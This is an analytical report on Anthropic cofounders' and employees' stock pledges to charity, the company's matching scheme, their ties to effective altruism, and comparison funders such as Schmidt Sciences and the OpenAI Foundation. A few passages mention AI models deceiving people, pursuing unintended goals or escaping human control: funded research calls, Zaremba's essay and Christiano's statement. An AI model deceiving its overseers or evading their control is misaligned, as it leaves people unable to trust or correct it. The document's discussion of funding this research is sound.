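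Any of these three could have signed a pledge or given money quietly, and nobody has published a thorough search. Even so, AFP's description in *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) of "many" founders and staff with close ties is too imprecise about the founders. The Amodeis and Clark have about 43% of the pledged shares. Brown, Olah and McCandlish have another 43%, worth $69 billion at the December price, and Kaplan has the rest.

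All seven cofounders clearly share a history. Most of them worked together at OpenAI on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models, some had known each other for years before that, and they left as a group to start Anthropic. In the video they repeatedly mention how much they trust each other. So even those with no link to effective altruism have spent a decade with colleagues who have one, and might well ask them for advice about where to give. That would connect them indirectly to the movement, but it wouldn't make them members or oblige them to follow the advice.

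### How they talk about effective altruism now

Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the two cofounders with the strongest ties to effective altruism, have also done the most to distance themselves from it. Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. Many people in the movement found this hard to accept because her husband is one of its best-known figures.

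The Trump administration's attacks on the movement in 2026 can't explain her remark, because she made it earlier. The FTX scandal might explain it, or she might have been cautious as an executive whose customers have no interest in the company's philosophical origins. She may also have meant it, since people can marry into a movement and sit on the board of one of its charities without thinking of themselves as part of it.

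The cofounders have said less about changing their minds on charity. Kaplan publicly described the car journey in April 2025, a few weeks after the Wired interview, and seemed happy to be associated with finding the causes that do the most good. In his essay, Dario Amodei defends philanthropy against what he calls a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" among rich people in technology. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) in June that philanthropy is part of how the cofounders think the company should be run. They have dropped the effective altruist label, but they still talk about charity in ways an effective altruist would recognise. Their gifts will be better evidence of what they believe than the labels they use or how they talk, but there are very few gifts to examine.

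### What they have given so far

The largest known gift appears in the small print of the ownership table. Anthropic lists Dario Amodei with 245 million shares, but 4.6 million of them are in donor-advised funds. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them through proxy agreements, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $550 million on December 3, more than Buterin's coins raised for FLI. They were presumably worth less when he gave them.

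The gift is irrevocable, so it counts for more than the pledge, but it is only about 2% of his listed stake. As with FLI's donor-advised fund, the public can see the contribution but doesn't know which charities have received money from it or will.

The other cofounders may have made similar gifts. The table includes shares a person can vote, so it would leave out any they gave away without keeping the vote. McCandlish has about 9 million fewer shares than any of the others, but he could have sold some or started with fewer.

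Only one gift has been announced since the listing. Pollard reports that on November 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that at least one cofounder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children. Bessent didn't say who would give or how much. Few effective altruists would consider savings accounts for children in a rich country a top cause. But the gift fits Dario Amodei's concern about inequality, and it would be a cheap way to improve relations with an administration that has been hostile to the company's supposed philosophy.

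Anthropic itself has made several charitable commitments this year, including $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. These don't count towards the cofounders' pledge.

### Will they follow through?

Most people who promise to give away a fortune haven't done so, at least not yet. Fore notes this criticism of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started to get billionaires to give away most of their wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison all signed it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, says the very rich often give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy.

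Some of the most pointed doubts about the pledge come from inside effective altruism. One sceptic, who makes grants to animal charities and knows many Anthropic employees, trusts the employees but not the founders. Some employees have signed binding agreements to donate part of their stock, while the founders have signed nothing known to bind them. The sceptic adds that the founders have said nothing sympathetic about effective altruism in years, and that running a company like Anthropic must have changed how they see the world. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, similarly told Transformer that effective altruists have worried for years about people's values drifting, and that this has happened to some of their leading figures.

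The same sceptic offered to bet, at even odds, that Dario Amodei would give away less than $1 billion, a small part of his wealth, by June 2027. The bet has since become a poor test of Amodei's sincerity, because he could fall short just by obeying the lock-up, which stops insiders from selling or giving away most of their shares after a listing. The lock-up may apply to the cofounders until November 2027, though a portion of their shares could be released around the middle of May, only weeks before the bet's deadline. If the shares already in his donor-advised funds count, Amodei is a little over halfway to $1 billion at December's price.

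The low base rate is better evidence about when the cofounders will give than about whether they ever will, since many signers of the Giving Pledge are still alive and could still give. The difference between giving late and never giving matters less to charities, especially in AI safety, where many donors and grantees think the next few years matter most. Even an enormous gift in 2045 might come too late to help.

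Callahan thinks the cofounders will eventually give because there is little else to do with so much money, and asked whether they would really leave a child $14 billion. A cofounder who kept the pledge in full at the December price would still have nearly $6 billion, so giving wouldn't change how any of them lives. This makes his prediction somewhat more plausible, but the same was true of the earlier billionaires, and many of them kept their money.

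Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has written scathingly about effective altruism, also told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's people to mostly honour their pledges, because they seem "very smart and morally motivated". Despite his caution about past donors, Soskis thinks people who made their money from AI feel both peril and promise, which should make them give sooner.

A more specific reply is that some of the cofounders gave when it was a financial sacrifice. A graduate student who donates $10,000 has shown more commitment than a billionaire who announces a percentage. This argument is fairly convincing for Dario Amodei, and his donor-advised funds strengthen it. It can't be made for Brown, Olah or McCandlish, because there is no comparable public record for them. They may be just as generous, but an outsider has to judge them mostly by the base rate and by the people they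 associate with.

The pledge may do less than some hope to make AI safety funding more independent, because the cofounders with the best evidence of follow-through, the Amodeis, are also the closest to effective altruism. If the doubts about the other cofounders prove right, much of the money from donors with no link to the movement would never arrive, and what did arrive would come from people who have known Karnofsky for well over a decade.

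Having seven pledgers helps a little. Each has a stake worth more than $27 billion, so a great deal could reach charity even if several gave nothing. But their decisions aren't independent, because they work together, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce what they could all give. They also share a reason to wait, because a later gift would be bigger if Anthropic's shares keep rising. Some observers expect them to save their money for the period when AI becomes most powerful. Others expect them to take the welfare of AI systems seriously as a cause, since few other donors will.

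Giving away some of the money early would do more to settle the argument than further statements. The sceptic suggested that the seven could together sell $1 billion of shares, about half a percent of what they own, then give away all the proceeds and name the recipients. If they sold shares in the listing, they may already have the cash. Otherwise, their first real opportunity to sell will come in May 2027. US rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of shares within two business days, so the Amodeis, at least, will have to disclose how many shares they give away, though not which charities end up with the money.

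## Anthropic employees' donated shares and the company match

Anthropic's employees have pledged just under a fifth as much stock as the cofounders, but the company adds its own shares to their donations, which more than triples the total. By a rough calculation, almost four-fifths of the money would come from people who joined by the end of 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller and more of its staff came from AI safety circles. Most of the donated money could therefore come from people with ties to effective altruism, even if the typical employee today has none.

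### How the match works

Anthropic pays its employees partly in stock that vests in stages. They can pledge some of it to charity, and when they donate the shares, Anthropic adds more. For employees who joined by 2024, it adds three shares for each one they give, on up to half of their stock. For those who joined later, it adds one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter. Canelakes took both ratios from plan documents that Anthropic filed before its listing. Employees who joined and pledged on the older terms seem to have kept them.

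| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $1 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic adds | $3 million | $1 million |
| Total for charity | $4 million | $2 million |
| Stock the employee must own for a full match | $2 million | $4 million |

The limit on how much stock Anthropic will match affects the total donated, as does the match ratio. Suppose two employees each own $4 million of stock and give as much as Anthropic will match. The one who joined in 2023 gives $2 million and Anthropic adds $6 million, so charity gets $8 million, twice what the employee owned. The one who joined in 2025 gives $1 million and Anthropic adds $1 million, so charity gets $2 million, a quarter of what the earlier employee directs.

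Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why it made the match less generous, but cost is a likely reason. For every 100 shares it paid an early employee, it could give another 150 to charity. Under the newer terms, it could give at most 25.

The offer is generous enough that even someone who only wanted to support a local school would have good reason to accept it, so accepting it is weak evidence of a person's philosophy. US donors who give shares that have risen in value can usually deduct the full market value, and they pay no tax on the gain. A Californian who sold $1 million of shares that had cost almost nothing might keep about $650,000. Donating those shares on the older terms would send $4 million to charity and also give the donor a tax deduction.

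About half of the staff take part, according to Canelakes. That is evidence that giving is normal at the company, but not that the staff are mostly effective altruists. The other half may include people who don't want to give and people too new to own much stock.

Pollard reports that Anthropic matches gifts with Class N stock, which, under the terms in Anthropic's filing, is worth the same as ordinary stock but has no voting rights. It generally turns into voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through 33 exhibits, including the matching contract and two proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities. So charitable funds may come to own several percent of Anthropic, but they will have little power to challenge how it behaves.

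### Donor-advised funds and binding promises

Employees can make these gifts through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. The employee transfers shares to the fund's sponsor, a charity that becomes their legal owner. The sponsor sells the shares when it can and keeps the proceeds in an account under the employee's name. The employee then recommends grants from the account, which sponsors nearly always approve.

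An employee can't take the shares back but has no deadline for recommending grants. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard he expects this generation to give quickly because people working in AI can already see its effects. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in people thinking well of these accounts.

Employees cannot take back shares they have already put in a fund. They still own the shares they have promised through the matching programme, but the agreement to donate them is reportedly legally binding. Some employees have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge, which is not legally binding.

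Even a binding agreement only commits the shares to charity in general. The employee could fund a university building or an opera house instead of AI safety or malaria nets. The Giving What We Can pledge specifies effective charities, but nobody can enforce it.

Each participating employee has an account and can advise on how its money is given without asking a committee or Anthropic, so the employees' money may be more independent than it looks. This arrangement also makes the results hard to check, because outsiders will mostly have to rely on what donors and charities choose to disclose.

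### How much employees have promised

TechCrunch estimated in November that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, for a total of $76 billion. Canelakes reports that these figures are based on a share price of $95. At that price, the total is about 800 million shares, or between 4% and 5% of the company. Those shares would be worth about $96 billion at the December 3 price of $119.68, and $59 billion at the late November low.

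If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part, the average participant would direct nearly $29 million at the $95 price, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in 2026. The amounts vary enormously between employees, and some of the pledged stock may belong to people who have left. Still, a few dozen well-paid early engineers could together direct more than any AI safety donor has given in a year, except Coefficient Giving.

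TechCrunch's figures also allow an estimate of how much of the stock gets the better match. The match would total $69 billion if every pledge earned three for one, and $23 billion if every pledge earned one for one. A match of $53 billion therefore implies that about $15 billion of the pledges are on the older, three-for-one terms and $8 billion on the newer, one-for-one terms. With the match included, employees on the older terms would direct $60 billion of the $76 billion, or 79%. TechCrunch may have had to guess at the mix, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. But early employees would direct most of the money under any plausible mix, because the company adds three shares for each one they give.

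Much less than this has been transferred. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for its charitable matching between October 2025 and March 2026. The expense is non-cash because the company pays in shares. If the expense reflects the value of the shares Anthropic added, employees must have given between $220 million (if all of them were on the older terms) and $660 million (if all of them were on the newer ones).

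The expense is about an eightieth of the estimated $53 billion match, partly because the company's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing. Adjusted for that, the six months' expense is still only about a twentieth of the match, so employees had probably promised far more stock than they had handed over. A rough guess circulating among donors in early 2026 was that about 99% of the stock meant for these funds had been promised but not yet donated.

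### Why most of the money has to wait until spring

Before the listing, employees could sell shares only when Anthropic arranged a sale. In February 2026, it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, according to Transformer. They reportedly sold about $5 billion for themselves, with a limit of $10 million each. Their donor-advised funds could reportedly sell a total of only $250 million, although employees wanted to sell more. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the funds' sponsor set the $250 million limit, and the account rests partly on private information.

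If the account is right, the funds raised one dollar for every twenty that employees took home. This ratio doesn't measure how generous the employees were, because the limit stopped them from doing more, but it shows that giving shares to a fund early doesn't guarantee early money for charity, since the donor no longer controls when the fund can sell.

Even so, $250 million is more than two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety and related work in 2025. The funds have had cash available for grants since the spring, but nobody outside seems to know how much they have granted, to AI safety or anything else. The employees who sold $5 billion of stock may also have donated some of the proceeds, though probably without a match.

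The rest is subject to the lock-up, which prevents most holders from selling for up to 180 days after November 18, or until May 17, 2027. It could end earlier if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. Pollard reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares during this period, so many of the promised shares can't enter a fund until spring.

Charities also can't know what the gifts will be worth by then. The 800 million shares in TechCrunch's estimate are nearly as many as the 980 million that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold at the listing. Employees may have to work several more years before they own some of these shares, so they won't all reach the market in May. But employees will be selling for themselves at the same time, and if many of the funds sell at once, they may push down the share price and leave themselves less money for grants.

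### Evidence from conferences, pledges and hiring

Transformer counted nearly thirty Anthropic employees registered for a San Francisco effective altruism conference in early 2026, which is the closest thing to a statistic about the workforce. Even if Anthropic then had only half of today's staff, that was about 1% of its employees. Three of them were recruiters, who may have gone to look for candidates rather than because they belonged to the movement.

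Anthropic presumably wouldn't have sent the recruiters unless it expected to find people worth hiring. This suggests the company was still recruiting from the movement five years after its founding, even though its leaders had tried to distance themselves from the name.

Transformer's comparison between companies is more informative than the count alone. More than twice as many people registered for the conference from Anthropic as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. Most reasons for missing a conference should apply at every company. Geography could explain part of the difference, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it can't explain the difference from OpenAI, which is in San Francisco, as Anthropic is. Effective altruists are probably much more common at Anthropic than at its rivals, though they could still be a small minority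 there.

Signing the Giving What We Can pledge is better evidence of an individual's ties to effective altruism than attending a conference, because signers commit to giving money to effective charities. One signer is Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character and was once married to William MacAskill, who co-founded both the pledge and the movement. Transformer says that dozens of other Anthropic employees, "if not hundreds", have almost certainly signed too. That guess is reasonable, but it ranges from about 1% of the workforce to roughly 10%. Many signers' names are public, so a researcher could compare them with a staff list, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

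Even a complete list of signers wouldn't show exactly who belongs to the movement, because some people follow its advice without signing anything, and others signed as students and have since lost interest. The pledge also covers at least 10% of income, which for an early employee could be tiny compared with half of a large stock holding.

Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith joined Anthropic from a senior position at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes working there full-time from the beginning of 2019 and leaving at the end of October 2025 to start at Anthropic in mid-November.

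Carlsmith had led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, especially those about AI. He recalls the team's hypotheses being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." His new job at Anthropic was to help design Claude's character. He therefore helped form the main AI safety funder's view of the problem and now works for the company whose staff may become its largest group of new donors.

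That is a close tie between two institutions, but it is weak evidence about the other 5,000 employees. The people with the strongest ties also don't always have the most to give. Carlsmith joined after 2024, so he would get the less generous match, on stock he received at a much higher price than the early staff did. Karnofsky's own shares are worth little compared with those of his wife, Daniela Amodei.

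Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", as Transformer reports. He is well placed to know, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he raised it as a possible complication for the groups that might review Anthropic's work. But the AI safety community includes rationalists, academics and others who have never had much to do with effective altruism.

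US campaigns must report the employers of their larger donors, so political donations are one of the few kinds of giving where the public can see individual employees' choices. Transformer found that Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to support four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who both favour AI safety legislation. Some employees will therefore spend their own money on AI policy, but it's unclear whether they gave as effective altruists or as employees, since Anthropic has also funded a group that backs Bores. The sum is also tiny compared with the stock they have pledged, and donor-advised funds can't give to campaigns.

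Charities in other fields also expect to benefit. Woo writes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism and that groups working on neglected causes, such as wild animal welfare, are preparing for a windfall. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. These groups talk to potential donors, so their expectations have some basis, but they are weaker evidence than actual donations.

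### Vendrov's account of joining

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role between October 2022 and May 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and adding that all the cofounders had done so. He found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job depended on his answer, and said yes.

The recruiter's figure is puzzling because the cofounders' pledge is now 80%, and the company matched gifts only up to half of an employee's stock. The cofounders may have raised their pledge later, or the recruiter may have been asking for a moral commitment beyond the matching programme. Vendrov may also have misremembered. He wrote down very little at the time and warns that he is giving the gist of conversations, with some personal details changed.

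If his memory is roughly right, charitable giving was at least sometimes part of how Anthropic recruited people. Such a question would attract candidates who already wanted to give and put off some who didn't. But candidates who thought the job might depend on saying yes had a reason to say it, so an early pledge isn't always a sign of conviction.

Other scenes in the memoir suggest that people at the company felt awkward about money. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a cofounder objected on Slack, the office messaging service. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar", he wrote, adding that he would prefer rice and beans. When someone remarked at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk, Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and an awkward pause followed.

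About forty people worked in the office when Vendrov started. The lunch conversation suggests that concern about AI risk was the expected view, though not everybody held it. But people can worry about AI risk without being effective altruists, and Vendrov cautions that he is describing one person's experience, not what Anthropic is like. His account is even weaker evidence about the company in 2026, which has more than a hundred times as many employees as that office did.

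### Why early employees count for more

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. She doesn't give a number, but her description fits Vendrov's and the backgrounds of several cofounders. She also reports that, according to former employees and others who know the company, Anthropic has sometimes struggled to keep its safety culture as it has grown.

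That growth has changed the workforce much faster than it has changed who owns the stock. Companies usually set a new employee's stock offer in dollars, so the same offer buys fewer shares as the price rises. Even an employee hired in February 2026 had made large gains by the time the company listed, but someone hired in 2022 had received stock when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its February valuation.

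An invented example shows how this combines with the match. A company has 10 early employees who own $40 million of stock each and 90 later ones who own $4 million each, and everyone gives the most that the company will match. Each early employee gives $20 million, which the match turns into $80 million, so the ten direct $800 million. Each later employee gives $1 million, which becomes $2 million, so the ninety direct $180 million. The early employees, a tenth of the staff, therefore control more than four-fifths of the charitable money.

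Now suppose that six of the ten early employees are effective altruists, but only five of the ninety later ones are. A survey would show that 11% of the staff are effective altruists, but those eleven people would direct $490 million, half of the money. Nobody knows the real proportions at Anthropic, but this example shows why a figure like 1% at a conference is not enough to determine how much of the giving will come from effective altruists.

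A count of current staff also leaves out former employees. They could sell shares in February, so some of them still owned stock, and their views may have moved away from the company's. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September over safety concerns, spoke on the day of the listing at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI by itself. Nothing public shows whether Coxon has pledged any stock. But a former employee with similar views and a donor-advised fund could support charities that criticise Anthropic, partly with shares that Anthropic had contributed as a match.

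Relations between Anthropic and the wider AI safety community have also worsened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Early employees who came from that community may now have to choose between old friends who share this view and colleagues who don't, so people who belonged to the same circle in 2021 may not want to fund the same groups in 2027.

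Most employees will also have little time to decide. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one area of technology usually haven't had time to understand the problems charities deal with. AI safety may be an exception, because Anthropic's researchers know the technical work well enough to judge some of it themselves. For other causes, they will probably ask for advice, and advisers are already competing to give it. An early employee with friends at Coefficient Giving knows whom to ask, while someone who joined from a bank last year probably doesn't, but also has much less to give.

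## Four donors for comparison: Eric Schmidt, Jed McCaleb, the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Donors without friends at Coefficient Giving usually have to hire someone to choose their grants. Few people have experience making AI safety grants, and many of those who do have worked for Coefficient Giving or for groups it funds. A donor from outside effective altruism could therefore end up with the movement's former staff deciding where the money goes.

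Four donors with weaker or less certain ties to the movement offer some evidence about this: Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI; and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation hired a senior grantmaker from Coefficient Giving to run its medical research programme, but the head of its AI programme had spent the previous decade at OpenAI.

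### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and most of his wealth comes from its shares. His best-documented tie to the other donors is his investment in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, which Tallinn and Moskovitz also joined. He and his wife, Wendy, founded Schmidt Sciences, which has five centres covering AI, astrophysics, biology, climate and how science is organised. In August 2026 Schmidt Sciences announced $26 million for climate researchers, and the couple are also paying for a space telescope. Someone who compared causes the way effective altruists do would be unlikely to fund this mix.

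Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme is fairly small. The organisation announced it in February 2025 and later reported more than $10 million in grants to 27 research projects, or roughly $370,000 each. Coefficient Giving spent about 35 times as much on technical AI safety and related work in 2025.

Schmidt Sciences invited applications for larger grants in 2026.

| 2026 call | Subject | Size of each award |
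|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced models | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above |
| AI interpretability (pilot) | Detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models | $300,000 to $1 million |
| Multi-agent safety, with four partners | Risks that arise when many AI agents interact | Up to $300,000, or up to $1 million |

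A single award at the top of the first range would equal half of what the programme had given out by that point in 2025. Depending on how many applicants win, the 2026 total could be slightly above the earlier figure or several times as large.

The first aim of Schmidt Sciences' call for research, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, is to learn why safety-trained models still pick up goals that fail in unfamiliar situations or under pressure. Yudkowsky's institute was writing about versions of this problem long before most computer scientists took it seriously. Schmidt Sciences is therefore a different source of money for work on some of the same questions, and its calls are for research, not for campaigns to stop AI development.

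An effective altruist job and funding board advertised Schmidt Sciences' largest call (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*) and the smaller pilot (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*). This is weak evidence of a tie to effective altruist networks, because university research offices advertised Schmidt Sciences' calls too. Oregon State listed the first call, and University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists the multi-agent one.

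One partner in the multi-agent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation, does have roots in the movement. It started with money from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which invested in Anthropic in the same round as Schmidt. Google DeepMind, Google's charity Google.org and the British research agency ARIA are also taking part in the call.

Researchers and teams anywhere in the world can apply to the two larger calls, but that doesn't show whose opinion decides between them. The people connected to the programme are mostly academic computer scientists. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University is a grantee, and Schmidt Sciences has also supported the safety research of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Schmidt Sciences has joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Kolter and Bengio sit on the fund's advisory board, along with the cryptographer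 Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln.

This circle is different from the one around Coefficient Giving, but it is also small. Kolter receives Schmidt money, advises a fund that also receives it, and chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. A researcher whom both circles overlook would still struggle to find a funder.

### Jed McCaleb

McCaleb made his money in cryptocurrency. In 2010 he set up Mt. Gox, the first big bitcoin exchange, and sold it the following year, well before it collapsed. He then co-founded Ripple, whose currency is XRP, and later Stellar, a rival network. Ripple's founders kept a fifth of all XRP. McCaleb spent about eight years selling his share and finished in 2022, so his giving no longer depends on the price of XRP.

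Effective altruism had nothing to do with how McCaleb got rich. His interest in AI risk is closer to Tallinn's, because he donated to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, years before the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) existed.

As a second funder of SFF in 2021, McCaleb relied on the same panel as Tallinn. But each funder in an SFF round can decide separately how far to trust each recommender, so the same panel can produce different grants for two funders. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as its funders for the second half of 2023. FLI's $1.5 million went to four organisations, three of them policy groups, while Tallinn's recommended grants also covered about thirty others. The two funders may have agreed to divide the organisations between them, and Tallinn is one of FLI's directors, so the difference doesn't clearly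 show that a second funder adds an independent opinion.

McCaleb also finances two organisations of his own. The Astera Institute pays mostly for science, including work on building AI modelled on the brain. The Navigation Fund makes grants for causes including farm animals, climate, criminal justice reform and AI safety. Like Tallinn, McCaleb has put money into both making AI more capable and making it safer.

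The Navigation Fund's president, David Coman-Hidy, used to run The Humane League, an animal charity that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded heavily. McCaleb therefore chose someone from effective altruist circles to lead his grantmaking, but from their animal welfare side. Coman-Hidy's career is little evidence of what he thinks about competing approaches to AI safety. He presumably depends on staff or outside advisers for those grants, so their backgrounds matter more than his.

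### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation could outspend every AI safety donor described so far, except perhaps the people who own Anthropic shares. When OpenAI reorganised in the autumn of 2025, the Foundation ended up with 26% of the company, a stake usually valued at about $130 billion. AFP dates that estimate to the reorganisation, but *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives the same figure for a year later, so it may be out of date. The Foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board of directors.

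The OpenAI Foundation has started slowly relative to its size. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the estimated value of its stake in OpenAI. He also repeated a longer-term commitment of $25 billion for both cures for diseases and "AI resilience".

AI resilience is a much broader idea than AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, compares resilience to the hydrants, building codes and fire brigades that let people live with fire. He writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He now considers alignment one part of a larger problem. The programme will begin with biological threats, cybersecurity, the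 safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

Zaremba told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, "There is no way to align fire." Comparing AI to fire works well for jobs or cybersecurity, where people have to adapt to what a technology makes possible, but it works badly for model safety, because fire can't deceive anyone. Zaremba seems to know this, since his essay warns that models could deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them.

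By June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants. An even split among the four subjects would have given model safety about $33 million, roughly what SFF expects to give to all its causes this year. The Foundation had already announced $100 million for life sciences and $250 million for research on AI's economic effects.

The OpenAI Foundation also funds many groups that have no connection to AI safety. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million, including arts organisations, newsrooms and groups that help people find housing or claim disability benefits. They can use the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. These grants make the Foundation's philanthropy very different from Coefficient Giving's, but they don't help a safety researcher looking for a second funder.

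### Who decides at the OpenAI Foundation

Taylor announced five senior appointments in the spring of 2026.

| Person | Job at the Foundation | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Trefethen | Head of life sciences and curing diseases | Coefficient Giving |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Head of AI resilience | Co-founder of OpenAI |
| Anna Makanju | Head of AI for civil society and philanthropy | Vice-president at OpenAI |
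| Robert Kaiden | Chief financial officer | Deloitte, Twitter and Inspirato |
| Jeff Arnold | Director of operations | Early member of OpenAI; also Oracle and Dropbox |

Three of the five had worked at OpenAI and one at a funder linked to effective altruism. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director at the time. Given these backgrounds, its staff may see AI much as OpenAI does. For a funder that is supposed to support independent checks on AI companies, that is arguably a worse limitation than seeing AI as Coefficient Giving does.

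The board also helps choose grants. For an earlier round of community grants worth $40.5 million, outside advisers read applications from more than 3,000 nonprofits, but the board made the final decisions, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced new members of OpenAI's boards, including David Vélez, who founded the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY.

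Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, has far closer ties to the movement. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, he and Dario Amodei were both advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time, and helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). He was also among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and more recently worked on AI testing for the US government.

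His appointment partly restores a connection that OpenAI had lost. Karnofsky joined the nonprofit's board after the 2017 grant, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021. She was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Christiano's main job is to help oversee safety across OpenAI, not to choose grants. The OpenAI Foundation has put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Сизов reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Christiano will also attend the company's board meetings without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns of a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", and doubts that the industry, including OpenAI, is on course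 to make that risk acceptable.

He could still affect the grants, since the board has made some of the decisions itself and he knows the technical field better than a banker does. But one director with strong ties to effective altruism doesn't make the Foundation an effective altruist funder, especially when the head of its AI programme came from OpenAI and half of the programme's subjects, cybersecurity and young people, have never been specialities of the movement.

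### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's founders have stronger links to effective altruism than OpenAI's, but the company's new fund may end up less connected to the movement than the OpenAI Foundation is. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) valued this at $48 billion, using Anthropic's last price as a private company. At the December 3 share price, 5% would be worth about $108 billion.

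The fund's stake can also grow. Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Suppose the baseline were $1 trillion, so that the original 5% was worth $50 billion. If the company's value rose to $2.25 trillion and the board made both of the additions allowed by then, the fund would own 9%, worth just over $200 billion. The fund's stake would have quadrupled in value while the company's value slightly more than doubled.

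Anthropic describes the fund's purposes in general terms. The fund might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example is helping workers who lose out because of AI, a problem to which the company had already committed $200 million. AI safety and interpretability research will mostly stay inside the company, because Anthropic considers it commercially useful as well as good for the public. The fund could therefore spend $100 billion as described without giving anything to an AI safety nonprofit.

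The money will also work differently from what the cofounders and employees have promised.

| | Cofounders' pledge | Employees' gifts and the match | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | About 7.5% | Between 4% and 5% | 5% at first |
| Who picks the recipients | Each cofounder | Each employee | Anthropic, by a method it hadn't announced in October |
| Who owns the shares after the transfer | The charity or charitable fund that receives them | The sponsor of a donor-advised fund | A company that Anthropic owns |

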